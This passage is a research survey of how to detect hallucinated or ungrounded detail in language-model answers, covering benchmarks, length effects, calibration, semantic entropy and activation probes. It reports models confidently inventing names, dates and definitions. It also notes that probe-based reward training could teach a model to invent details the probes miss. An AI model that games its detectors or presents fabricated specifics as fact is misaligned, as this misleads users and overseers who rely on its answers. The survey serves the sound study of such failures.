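If false answers contain as much detail as true ones, a reader or a detector can't use the amount of detail to tell them apart. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) produced such false answers by having a language model change one fact in each of 1,001 popular answers from a science forum. The model reversed a statement in 527 answers and replaced a term in the other 474, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators kept only the altered answers that were coherent, plausible and false.

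The answers in each pair were identical except for the replaced terms, so they contained nearly the same amount of detail. A detector that counted names, numbers or technical terms would have an AUC of about 0.5, because replacing one specific term with another doesn't change the count.

Nine language models were then tested on identifying the false answers. When they judged one answer at a time, their accuracy averaged 60% and ranged from 49% to 71%. When they were given the true and false versions side by side, it averaged 55%. Gemma-3-12B scored 71% on these pairs, and the other eight models scored between 48% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 67% on single answers and 60% on pairs.

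In the lie-detection tests by Miah and colleagues, models often relied on the amount of detail, with some success. Judges may do worse in ReFACT because they can no longer use this cue, but the science questions may also be harder. Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to recognise a false detail from its content. They did not test the same judges on answers with different amounts of detail, so their results do not show how much models normally rely on the amount.

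Wang and colleagues also asked the models to point to the error in each false answer. When the error was a replaced term, GPT-4o found it only 47% of the time. Across all the models, 61% of the wrong selections were unrelated in meaning to the actual error. About a fifth of the wrong selections were specific details, either technical terms or names, that were unrelated to the error.

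## Experiments that vary how much a model says and how specific it is

In the text comparisons, the person or model writing each answer chose its length. An experimenter can instead ask one model for answers of several lengths on the same subjects, which keeps the mix of familiar and obscure topics the same at each length. Other experiments change a detail in the answer, the wording of the question, or the model's training.

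### What longer answers add

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts also asked for a length of about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. A program split each answer into separate facts and checked each one against a Wikipedia page, then used a Google search if the page didn't support it. The program's verdicts on 786 facts agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

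GPT-4o's longer answers had a larger share of errors as well as more errors in total. The factual precision of its biographies was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

If we assume that a long biography consists of the short one plus extra material, with the same number of facts per word, the error rate is 5.5% in the first hundred words, about 10% in the second hundred and about 11% in each hundred after that. By this estimate, the facts GPT-4o added in long biographies were wrong about twice as often as those it included in short ones. Zhao and colleagues did not score a core claim separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether it was any less reliable in the long versions.

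Even for single facts, length is a weak cue to error. If we draw equal numbers of facts from the 100-word and 500-word biographies, about 63% of the wrong facts and 49% of the right ones will come from the 500-word biographies. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and an AUC of 0.57.

The researchers also set the answer lengths, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that lacks information writes more when no length is requested. A detector would mostly see answers written without a requested length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) also warns that prompting for longer answers may alter which facts a model mentions. Its prompt had to request longer answers because raising the limit on answer length did not lengthen them by itself.

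### Why precision falls with length

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. Early errors might cause later ones (error propagation). A model might become less accurate as the preceding text grows longer (long context). Or it might run out of facts it can recall reliably and turn to ones it recalls less reliably (facts exhaustion).

To test the effect of long context, they asked for a biography in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in 200 words, and they measured precision only in this section. The length of the first section made almost no difference. Precision was 92.50% after a short section on early life and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. After sections on personal life, it rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

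To test facts exhaustion, the researchers compared 400-word answers on a single topic with 400-word answers split between two topics. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Splitting the answers raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and personal life, for example, it rose from 82.49% to 85.35%. This fits the idea that GPT-4o has a limited number of reliable facts about someone's childhood and starts guessing when it has to write 400 words about it.

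The evaluator may also have lacked evidence for some true facts. It counted a fact as wrong if neither Wikipedia nor a single search supported it, and a long account of someone's childhood probably contains more facts that are true but hard to find. The rough error rates above also suggest that accuracy fell sharply after the first hundred words and changed little afterwards. If the model were gradually running out of facts it knew, each extra hundred words should be noticeably less accurate than the last.

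One of their examples doesn't fit facts exhaustion well. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly gave 2009 as the year he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. Its 100-word version had dated the appointment to February 2010, so the longer answer replaced a detail that the model could produce. Facts exhaustion is still the best supported of the three explanations for this model, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not examine GPT-4o's knowledge.

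### Whether one false detail points to others

Error propagation matters more for detecting ungrounded claims, because if errors tended to occur together, a reader who found that the model had invented the watchman Garrow would have reason to doubt that floods closed the bridge.

Zhao and colleagues marked each fact in a biography as supported or unsupported and found a correlation of about 0.1 between the marks of adjacent facts, and close to zero between those further apart. At an error rate of 9%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a fact has about an 18% chance of being wrong if the previous one was wrong, and an 8% chance if it was right. As a predictor of an error in the next fact, an error in the previous one has a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, but the AUC is only 0.55 because most wrong facts follow a right one. Some of the correlation may arise because the program that split the sentences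 can turn one mistake into two neighbouring errors.

However, this calculation compares each fact with the average for its own biography, so it removes differences in accuracy between biographies, which a detector could use. Suppose half the facts in a biography of an obscure engineer are wrong, in random order, while nearly all the facts about a film star are right. The correlation within each biography would be about zero. Finding one false detail would still be a good reason to doubt the rest, because it would suggest that the model has little accurate information about the person.

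In a second test, the researchers falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from the correct July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The rest of the biography had a precision of 91.17% after a falsified opening and 90.79% after the original one, so the false sentences did not lower precision overall.

This is a weak test of what happens when the core claim is ungrounded. The falsified sentences still had a precision of 82.95%, compared with 97.08% for the originals, because most of their content stayed true. Ford was still an American actor, and GPT-4o could use what it had learned about his films, which doesn't depend on his birthday. The researchers had also inserted the error themselves. When a model makes up a birthday because it has learned little about someone, that gap may also lead to other errors,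 and a detector could use this association even if the false birthday causes none of them. A better test would be to tell the model that a fire closed an obscure bridge, when floods actually did, and examine the details it adds.

Later studies disagree about how errors build up. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also altered the correctness of earlier text, and found that this did affect the accuracy of later text. Longer preceding text also reduced accuracy, even when the share of correct facts stayed the same, which conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' result on long context. However, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in hallucination towards the end of answers. One possible explanation is that a single false date has little effect on later text, while a largely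 false passage has more. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, so the results from GPT-4o's biographies are not enough to rule out error propagation in general.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Experimenters can ensure that a core claim is ungrounded by asking about something invented. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than two trillion tokens of text. Almost any claim a model generates about the Battle for Wagner, including its date, place and commanders, is therefore ungrounded.

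Six small open-weight models failed to decline 16.2% of the time when asked whether something exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, had the same weakness with invented terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 2.8% of questions about whether a term exists and 35.0% of questions about its meaning. A model can therefore identify a term as unfamiliar when asked directly, yet define it when the question presupposes that it exists.

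The 33.4% figure probably includes some reasonable answers. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug, so a model could reasonably answer that the term means skin inflammation caused by the drug. Jung and Gonen count a guess based on the parts of a term as declining to answer if it is openly tentative, but as a hallucination if it is confident.

Models also failed more often on questions about a term's uses, the origin of its name or related terms than on questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that the former allow a wider range of plausible answers. If so, models may make up answers more often when those answers would be harder for a reader to disprove.

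The benchmark scores only whether a model declines to answer. A one-line definition counts the same as a page of names and dates, so the results don't show how much detail the ungrounded answers contained. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require measuring the detail in grounded answers about similarly obscure things. The benchmark's set of real terms and names that appear at most 15 times in the same collection of text is a good starting point. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with the rate for these rare ones (0.76) and much less with the rate for common ones (0.32). Researchers could check which answers about the rare terms and names were grounded, then compare the number of details in those answers with the number in answers about invented things.

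A model that declines to answer can still invent details. Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which a model had declined. In 23 of them, the model made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or nonexistent. A reader who found those details false might mistakenly conclude that the model was also wrong to decline.

### When short answers are worse

Asking for short answers carries a risk, even if longer answers contain more errors, because a short answer leaves less room to correct a false assumption in the question. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on factual questions and on questions based on misinformation, much of it from satirical websites. Adding an instruction such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the models, by up to 20%.

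One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won an election. In an example of a bad answer, the model said it was Italy, cited *Le Monde* and described a confidential agreement called the "Colère" plan. These details make the story more convincing, but the model may not have invented them. The benchmark uses satirical articles partly because models are likely to have seen them in training. If the "Colère" plan came from such an article, the answer is false but grounded, and a detector for ungrounded claims should not flag it. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), a post about the same benchmark, also describes authoritative-sounding answers with fabricated details. However, the published results don't compare the amount of detail in true and false answers.

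Zhao and colleagues asked about subjects that exist, so their prompts contained no false assumption to correct. When a question does contain a false assumption, a good answer is longer partly because it explains the mistake, so a detector that penalised length would penalise the explanation.

Models sometimes write more than the user asked for, which can be a sign of uncertainty. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told them to answer as concisely as possible. Any answer longer than three tokens counted as verbose. On questions about research papers, verbose answers contained the words of the correct answer 27.61 percentage points less often than concise answers did. The models' internal uncertainty was also higher for verbose answers on all five sets of questions.

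This agrees with the finding in *The Illusion of Progress* that wrong short answers tend to be longer, and it is about as relevant to the core-claim question. But some of the verbose answers repeated the question, listed several possibilities or avoided being specific. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, one model wrote "It is very large", which is longer than "3029" but less detailed. Counting words and counting specific details could therefore give opposite results.

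The type of question can also account for much of the apparent effect of length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without them. Length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782 overall, but only 0.449 for narrow questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. Open-ended requests tend to produce longer answers and give a model more chances to make a mistake, so pooling them with narrow questions inflates the overall figure.

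Models may also treat a short text as incomplete and add to it. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models edit physicians' messages to make them more empathetic. When the original had fewer than 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. Messages of more than 600 characters gained very few. The factual precision of Mistral's edits was 0.65 for short messages and 0.88 for long ones, while that of Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. The same amount of added detail should therefore worry a reader more if it comes from Mistral than from Gemini.

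### Replacing uncertain details with vaguer ones

A developer could change what detail indicates by training a model to be specific only when it has good reason. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that replaces an uncertain claim with a vaguer one. For each question, they sampled 100 answers from Llama 3 8B, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the most common answer as the starting claim. GPT-4o then added the most similar remaining answers step by step and wrote a vaguer claim to cover each larger set.

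Suppose we ask when the hill-country bridge closed and get 100 answers, of which 40 are 1931, 25 are 1932, 15 are 1930 and the other 20 are scattered across the century. The claim "1931" covers 40 of them. Covering 80 requires a less specific claim, "between 1930 and 1932", and covering all 100 might require one as broad as "in the twentieth century".

The researchers used questions with known answers to choose how many answers a claim must cover. They looked for coverage levels that kept the error rate below a chosen limit, using a statistical method that allows for chance variation in the sample. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the error rate on new questions of the same kind will also stay below the limit. The results on two sets of test questions were consistent with this guarantee. It applies to the average over many questions, so it wouldn't establish how likely the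 claim about the bridge is to be true.

In a real example, the question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The most common answer was Kyiv, which is wrong. The next, less specific version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", is also wrong. The vaguest version dropped "central or eastern", so it no longer ruled out cities in western Ukraine.

The conjunction rule implies that accuracy should rise as claims become vaguer. Deciding which claims to make vague is harder. When the researchers simply told Llama to be less specific, it often replaced a name with "someone" and didn't adjust properly to the level of confidence they requested. They then trained it on examples from their system. The trained model kept July 4, 1776 as the founding date of the United States at every confidence level they tested. It changed Miguel Díaz's birthdate from "May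 8, 1994" to "the year 1994" when they asked for somewhat more confidence. At a higher level, it gave the almost uninformative answer that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

If a model rewrote its answers this way, a precise date would suggest that it had consistent information, and the likelihood ratio for detail should fall below 1. Precise claims might be only modestly more likely to be true than vague ones, because the system makes each vague claim just vague enough to pass the same confidence threshold. Precise claims would have an advantage mainly because some of them are far above that threshold. The model would also keep a wrong date, however precise, if it gave that date in all 100 samples.

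*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applied a similar idea to long answers from five models, including GPT-5.2. Its system splits an answer into separate claims and prompts the model for its confidence in each one. For each doubtful claim, the model writes progressively vaguer versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. For example, Google's chatbot Bard once wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Removing "very first" would have left a true, useful statement.

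To measure how much information a claim contains, they estimate how far it narrows down the possibilities:

information = 1 − log(number of matching entities) / log(number of entities of that type)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39, and the less specific "born in England" about 0.28. This score would be a better measure of specificity than a count of names and numbers, but it needs a database that records the property, and no database records details such as who kept a lantern on the kitchen shelf.

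On a measure that combines errors with lost information, making doubtful claims vaguer beat deleting them by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for other topics. The researchers also tried telling the models to match their level of detail to their certainty as they wrote. Among answers that kept the same amount of information, this instruction gave error rates averaging about 12 percentage points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for other topics. Together with the results from Llama, an earlier finding they cite, that models tend to be too specific, suggests that we shouldn't yet read a precise date from an ordinary model as a sign of certainty.

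*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) describes training models to give the most precise answer their confidence supports. It points out that a hedge such as "probably March 10, 1879" leaves unclear whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. The training target comes from agreement among a model's sampled answers, and outside references are used only to judge correctness. Detail from a model trained this way should therefore reflect what that model is confident about, including any mistakes it makes consistently.

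### Training for accuracy and detail together

Rewarding accuracy alone can teach a model to say very little, because one correct fact has perfect precision. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward with three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third depends on whether a language model judges the answer to be better than one from the original model. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count.

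The third part is there because a model can get a high score with true but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Most of the details were easy to check, but they did not support the core claim that he is an immigration attorney.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with several settings and tested it on six sets of questions. They set λ to zero for their main model, so its training did not directly reward detail.

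| Version | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% |
| Main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% |
| Strong reward for detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% |

Chen and colleagues report that their main model's answers are 23% more detailed than the original's, but they count only supported claims as detail. The total number of claims, supported or not, fell from about 46 to 40, so a reader who counted every name and date would probably have thought the new answers less detailed.

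Adding a strong reward for detail raised the total to about 61 claims, while precision hardly changed. The judge preferred these answers to the original model's only 45.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the main model, partly because they again included irrelevant facts. The extra detail was not a sign of lower accuracy, but it made the answers less useful.

These averages come from automatic evaluators and one small model, and they don't measure how often the core claim was right. But they do show that any detector with a fixed cutoff can flag the wrong answers. A detector that flagged answers with more than 50 claims would flag the typical answer from the version with the strong reward for detail and pass the typical answer from the original model, even though the original's claims were much less likely to be supported.

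## Measurements inside the model

A detector that counts details needs a new cutoff whenever training changes how much a model writes. Someone who can run the model can also ask it the same question again to see whether it still calls the watchman Thomas Garrow, or examine its activations from when it first wrote the name.

### Variation between repeated answers

Asking the same question again is the basis of semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question. A second language model compared the answers and put two in the same group if each implied the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The score depends on the probability P of each group, which can be estimated as the share of the samples that fall into it:

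semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of P × ln P)

If we ask for the watchman's name ten times and get ten different names, each group has a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3, the highest possible value for ten answers. If we ask why the bridge closed and get "floods" nine times and "a fire" once, the entropy is only 0.33. But this low score doesn't show that the model has any information about the bridge, because a model without any may also answer "floods" nearly every time. Semantic entropy is therefore better suited to details with many plausible alternatives, such as names, than to a core claim with one obvious guess.

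The method targets "confabulations" in the paper's narrow sense of arbitrary wrong answers, so it isn't designed to catch errors that a model repeats consistently. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. A version that measured variation in wording instead of meaning averaged 0.69, as did a simple probe trained on the model's final activations.

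Differences in detail between sampled answers can cause a false alarm. For a question about the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, some of the sampled answers were "1 October 1998" and others were just "1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers can also vary when the model is certain of every fact. For example, a model that rewrites part of a biography may discuss the person's family instead of their career. The researchers therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people into 150 factual claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The procedure could score the reason for the bridge's closure separately from the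 watchman's name, but the researchers did not test whether uncertain details predicted a wrong core claim.

### A probe for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented details as a model writes them. To get text full of such details, they added "Provide as many specific details and examples as possible" to their prompts. The prompts asked about specialised topics, notable people and landmark court cases, and some asked for references.

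Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations, and searched the web for each one. An entity had to be correct in its sentence, so a real person in the wrong role didn't count. Claude labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and the researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinated. Thomas Garrow would therefore count as hallucinated if no web page mentioned him, even if he existed and the model had learned his name from an old newspaper.

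The basic probe computes a probability for each token:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for that token, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002". A second version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

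The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024. The researchers trained the probes on long answers and trivia, and used the medical and mathematical questions only for testing.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
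| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities in the long factual answers, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated ones, the probe with adapters caught 72%, and semantic entropy caught 39%. A flag from the probe with adapters therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with about 2 for hedging or a high narrativity score, but the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. The probe also did about equally well on different types of entity, such as people and dates, so it wasn't just treating some types as riskier than others.

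In long answers, the probe scores each detail separately and ignores how many there are. The prompts also demanded as much detail as possible, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model volunteers more detail when it is guessing. The sentence that matters most to the engineer is that floods had undermined the central pier, and the probe might have nothing to score there because the sentence contains no name or date.

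The trivia test comes closer to the core-claim question because the only entity it scores is the answer. But it includes only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, which excludes borderline cases and probably made the task easier.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can miss false relations between real entities. For example, it could miss a false claim that a real senator blocked a real treaty. To capture such relations, Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", but the median labelled passage was only five tokens long. The claim that floods closed the bridge is also a relation between two real things.

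### Errors in the labels

The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. In a larger test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into 100 rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

False flags at this rate could greatly lower a detector's measured AUC. Suppose that 20% of the entities in a set of answers are invented, and that Claude labels all of these as hallucinated, along with a random 15.8% of the rest. About 39% of its "hallucinated" labels would then be wrong, and even a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of only 0.81. If 40% of the entities were invented, a perfect detector would have a measured AUC of about 0.90.

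The probe could therefore reach 0.90 only by also predicting some of Claude's mistakes, unless a large share of the entities were invented. This is plausible because Claude had instructions to be sceptical of highly specific or obscure claims. A probe that detected obscurity would be scored as correct when it flagged obscure but true details that Claude had mislabelled. The rate of false flags comes from Wikipedia passages and may differ for the models' own answers, so this calculation is only a reason for caution. Human labels for a few thousand entities would show how much of the result depends on Claude's mistakes.

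### Using the probe to stop answers

The researchers also used the probe to interrupt answers to a set of difficult short questions. The system replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The results for Llama-3.3-70B imply that, per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95 and correct answers from 212 to 96. The researchers consider this loss of correct answers too large for practical use.

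The adapters can also change what the model writes. In a few examples, models with lightly constrained adapters made fewer specific claims and expressed uncertainty more often. One gave a wrong name for a referee, then added that it could not confirm the name. Penalising changes to the model's output kept its behaviour close to the original and barely lowered the AUC.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to supply rewards for training on open-ended tasks. One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, another predicts whether it is hallucinated, and two more grade the model's corrections and retractions. This training could teach a model to invent details that the probes miss, so developers would need to check the results with a separate method.

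### What another model can read in the text

A probe can work on the activations of one model as it reads text written by another. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and had each model read the others' answers. The AUCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those the probes achieved on their own models' answers. The reading model received only the finished text, so most of the signal is available to an outside reader.

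The reader might recognise false facts or pick up differences in wording. Some evidence suggests that it uses its knowledge of the facts. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did better on text by smaller models than on text by larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller reader hasn't learned and can't confirm. (The probes on larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain some of their advantage.) *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) similarly found that models detected more false statements in the categories where they answered more questions correctly.

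If a probe depends on what the reading model knows, it should work well for a famous bridge, because the model may have learned when the bridge closed. It would help much less with the hill-country bridge, because no model is likely to have learned the watchman's name. The activations could show at most that "Thomas Garrow" is unfamiliar, and a real watchman's name would be just as unfamiliar. Details that nobody can check may therefore be the hardest for an outside reader to judge. The studies can't confirm this, because they need a label for every detail they score.

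Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared detectors built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and on Gemma 3. Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was built on, so a model's activations seem to carry some extra information about its own answers. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one built on the largest model.

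The paper's probes, applied before the model had written any of its answer, outperformed an ordinary linear probe applied after the answer was complete in eight of nine comparisons. No supporting detail exists before the answer begins, so the early signal must come from the question, perhaps from its difficulty or how familiar its subject is. The probes may therefore be partly detecting that the topic is obscure, which a reader may already know.

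Their probes did badly on new kinds of question. When they trained on two of three sets (trivia, mathematics and medical exams) and tested on the third, their method had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.63, and the ordinary linear probe had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57. The probes of Obeso and colleagues transferred much better, possibly because they were trained on long answers on many topics. In the same study, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers when both were tested on long answers. Good results on trivia are therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a page of local history.

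In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) also tested an observer smaller than the model that wrote the answers, since a larger one has an unfair advantage. They ran answers by Mistral (7 billion parameters) through SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) and used a classifier on SmolLM2's activations to find the token at which each hallucination began. They scored classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure than AUC when the target is rare. Guessing would score 0.005. The best classifier scored 0.242 using SmolLM2's activations and 0.221 using Mistral's own.

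The difference is too small to show that the outside observer was better. The test contained only 57 starting points, each classifier had only one training run, and the two simplest classifiers did better with Mistral's activations. A small outside observer can probably do about as well as the writer on this task.

A model that reads another model's response needs less knowledge of its own when it has the source documents. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave an observer model the documents, the question and the finished response, then trained a probe on the observer's average activations over the response. They tested four observers on 2,700 responses by six models from 2023, counting a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the documents. The AUCs ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. The probes achieved this partly by distinguishing models that hallucinate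 often from those that rarely do. When the researchers scored each model's responses separately, the best observer's average AUC was 0.857.

The researchers also tested response length as a sign of hallucination. Its AUC was 0.664 overall. Longer responses were more likely to contain hallucinations in question answering (0.712), but length was close to chance for summaries (0.515) and descriptions of structured data (0.482). When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the best probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881, so the probe detects far more than length. They did not make a similar comparison for the number of names and dates, which would show whether the probe also detects more than the amount of detail.

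### Familiar names and missing facts

Other studies examine what happens inside a model when it reads a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then split the models' activations into simpler features and looked for ones that distinguished known entities from unknown ones.

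Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

These features affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. When they removed that feature's influence, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The unknown-entity feature also weakened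 attention to the entity's name in the components that retrieve facts about the entity. Obeso and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study that found similar features.

A model could therefore invent some details because it misclassifies an unfamiliar entity as a known one. Suppose our bridge shares its name with a famous one, or appears in the training text only in a list of bridges. The name might activate the known-entity feature strongly enough for the model to answer, even though it has learned nothing about the closure or the watchman. It would then have to guess the details.

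This explanation is plausible but largely untested. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that fell between known and unknown, including the half-familiar names the explanation is about. They also studied single facts, so their results don't show whether a false sense of familiarity leads a model to add more detail. To test this, researchers could keep the intermediate cases, ask the model for a paragraph about each, and compare the strength of the feature with the number of invented names and dates.

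A model can also recognise a name without having the right facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge about the subject, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. Some false answers draw on real associations with the subject, and the model produces them in much the same way as true ones. On these answers, existing detectors had AUCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 for Llama. A probe might therefore flag a watchman at an unknown bridge but miss one the model wrongly associated with a famous bridge.

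*HACK* (2025) studies a related problem, in which changes to the prompt induce wrong answers to questions that a model has the knowledge to answer correctly. Such answers can be ungrounded even when the subject is familiar, because the model had the information but did not use it.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that responds to uncertainty more generally. It was active on news text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Just before a small Gemma model answered a question, the feature's strength predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUC of 0.73. This single feature, which nobody had trained to detect errors, did about as well as semantic entropy did on long answers, though the two were tested on different questions and models.

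### Asking a model what it made up

Even if a model's activations carry this information, asking the model may not be enough to get it. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether each sentence from their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUCs were 0.81 to 0.89 for trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers. Training the models for this task helped only slightly.

Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar gap. When they asked their four observer models whether the documents failed to support any part of a response, the AUCs ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, while probes on the same models scored at least 0.879. They used a single untuned prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. For now, a user who can only ask a chatbot whether it invented the watchman has much weaker evidence than a developer who can read the activations.

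Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can identify which words in a conversation it produced. They adapted a word-pair task from research on human reality monitoring and gave it to six models from the Gemma and Llama families. In some trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and generated the second. It then had to classify the second word as coming from the user or from itself.

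When asked immediately, the models identified all of their own words correctly. In a second experiment, the questions came only after the models had worked through 5 to 10 pairs of each kind. They correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied words. These figures average over conditions with and without feedback on each answer. Without feedback, they were 38.5% and 76.3%.

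Despite the higher figure for supplied words, the models were generally poor at recognising them. Without feedback, they attributed 76% of the supplied words to the user, but also about 62% of their own. Their average accuracy was only about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.3 was much better than the others at telling the two apart. After the delay, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right.

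A model could make a similar mistake about the watchman. It might invent the name Thomas Garrow early in a long conversation and later attribute it to the user. The name would then seem grounded in the conversation, although it would have no more support than before.

However, the experiment tested single words. A model that can identify its own words may still be unable to distinguish the words it learned from those it guessed. The researchers also left the limit on conversation length at the software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the models may have lost the relevant turns, and the missing text would partly explain the low scores. A chatbot's developer can avoid the problem by checking the saved conversation to see whether the user or the model mentioned the name first.

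## Cases of invented detail in deployed systems

Most chatbot users can't read the model's activations, so they find out that it invented something when a fact fails a check or a story stops making sense. Reports of such cases show that models do surround ungrounded claims with detail. The reports can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because they leave out the grounded answers.

### Invented lives and actions

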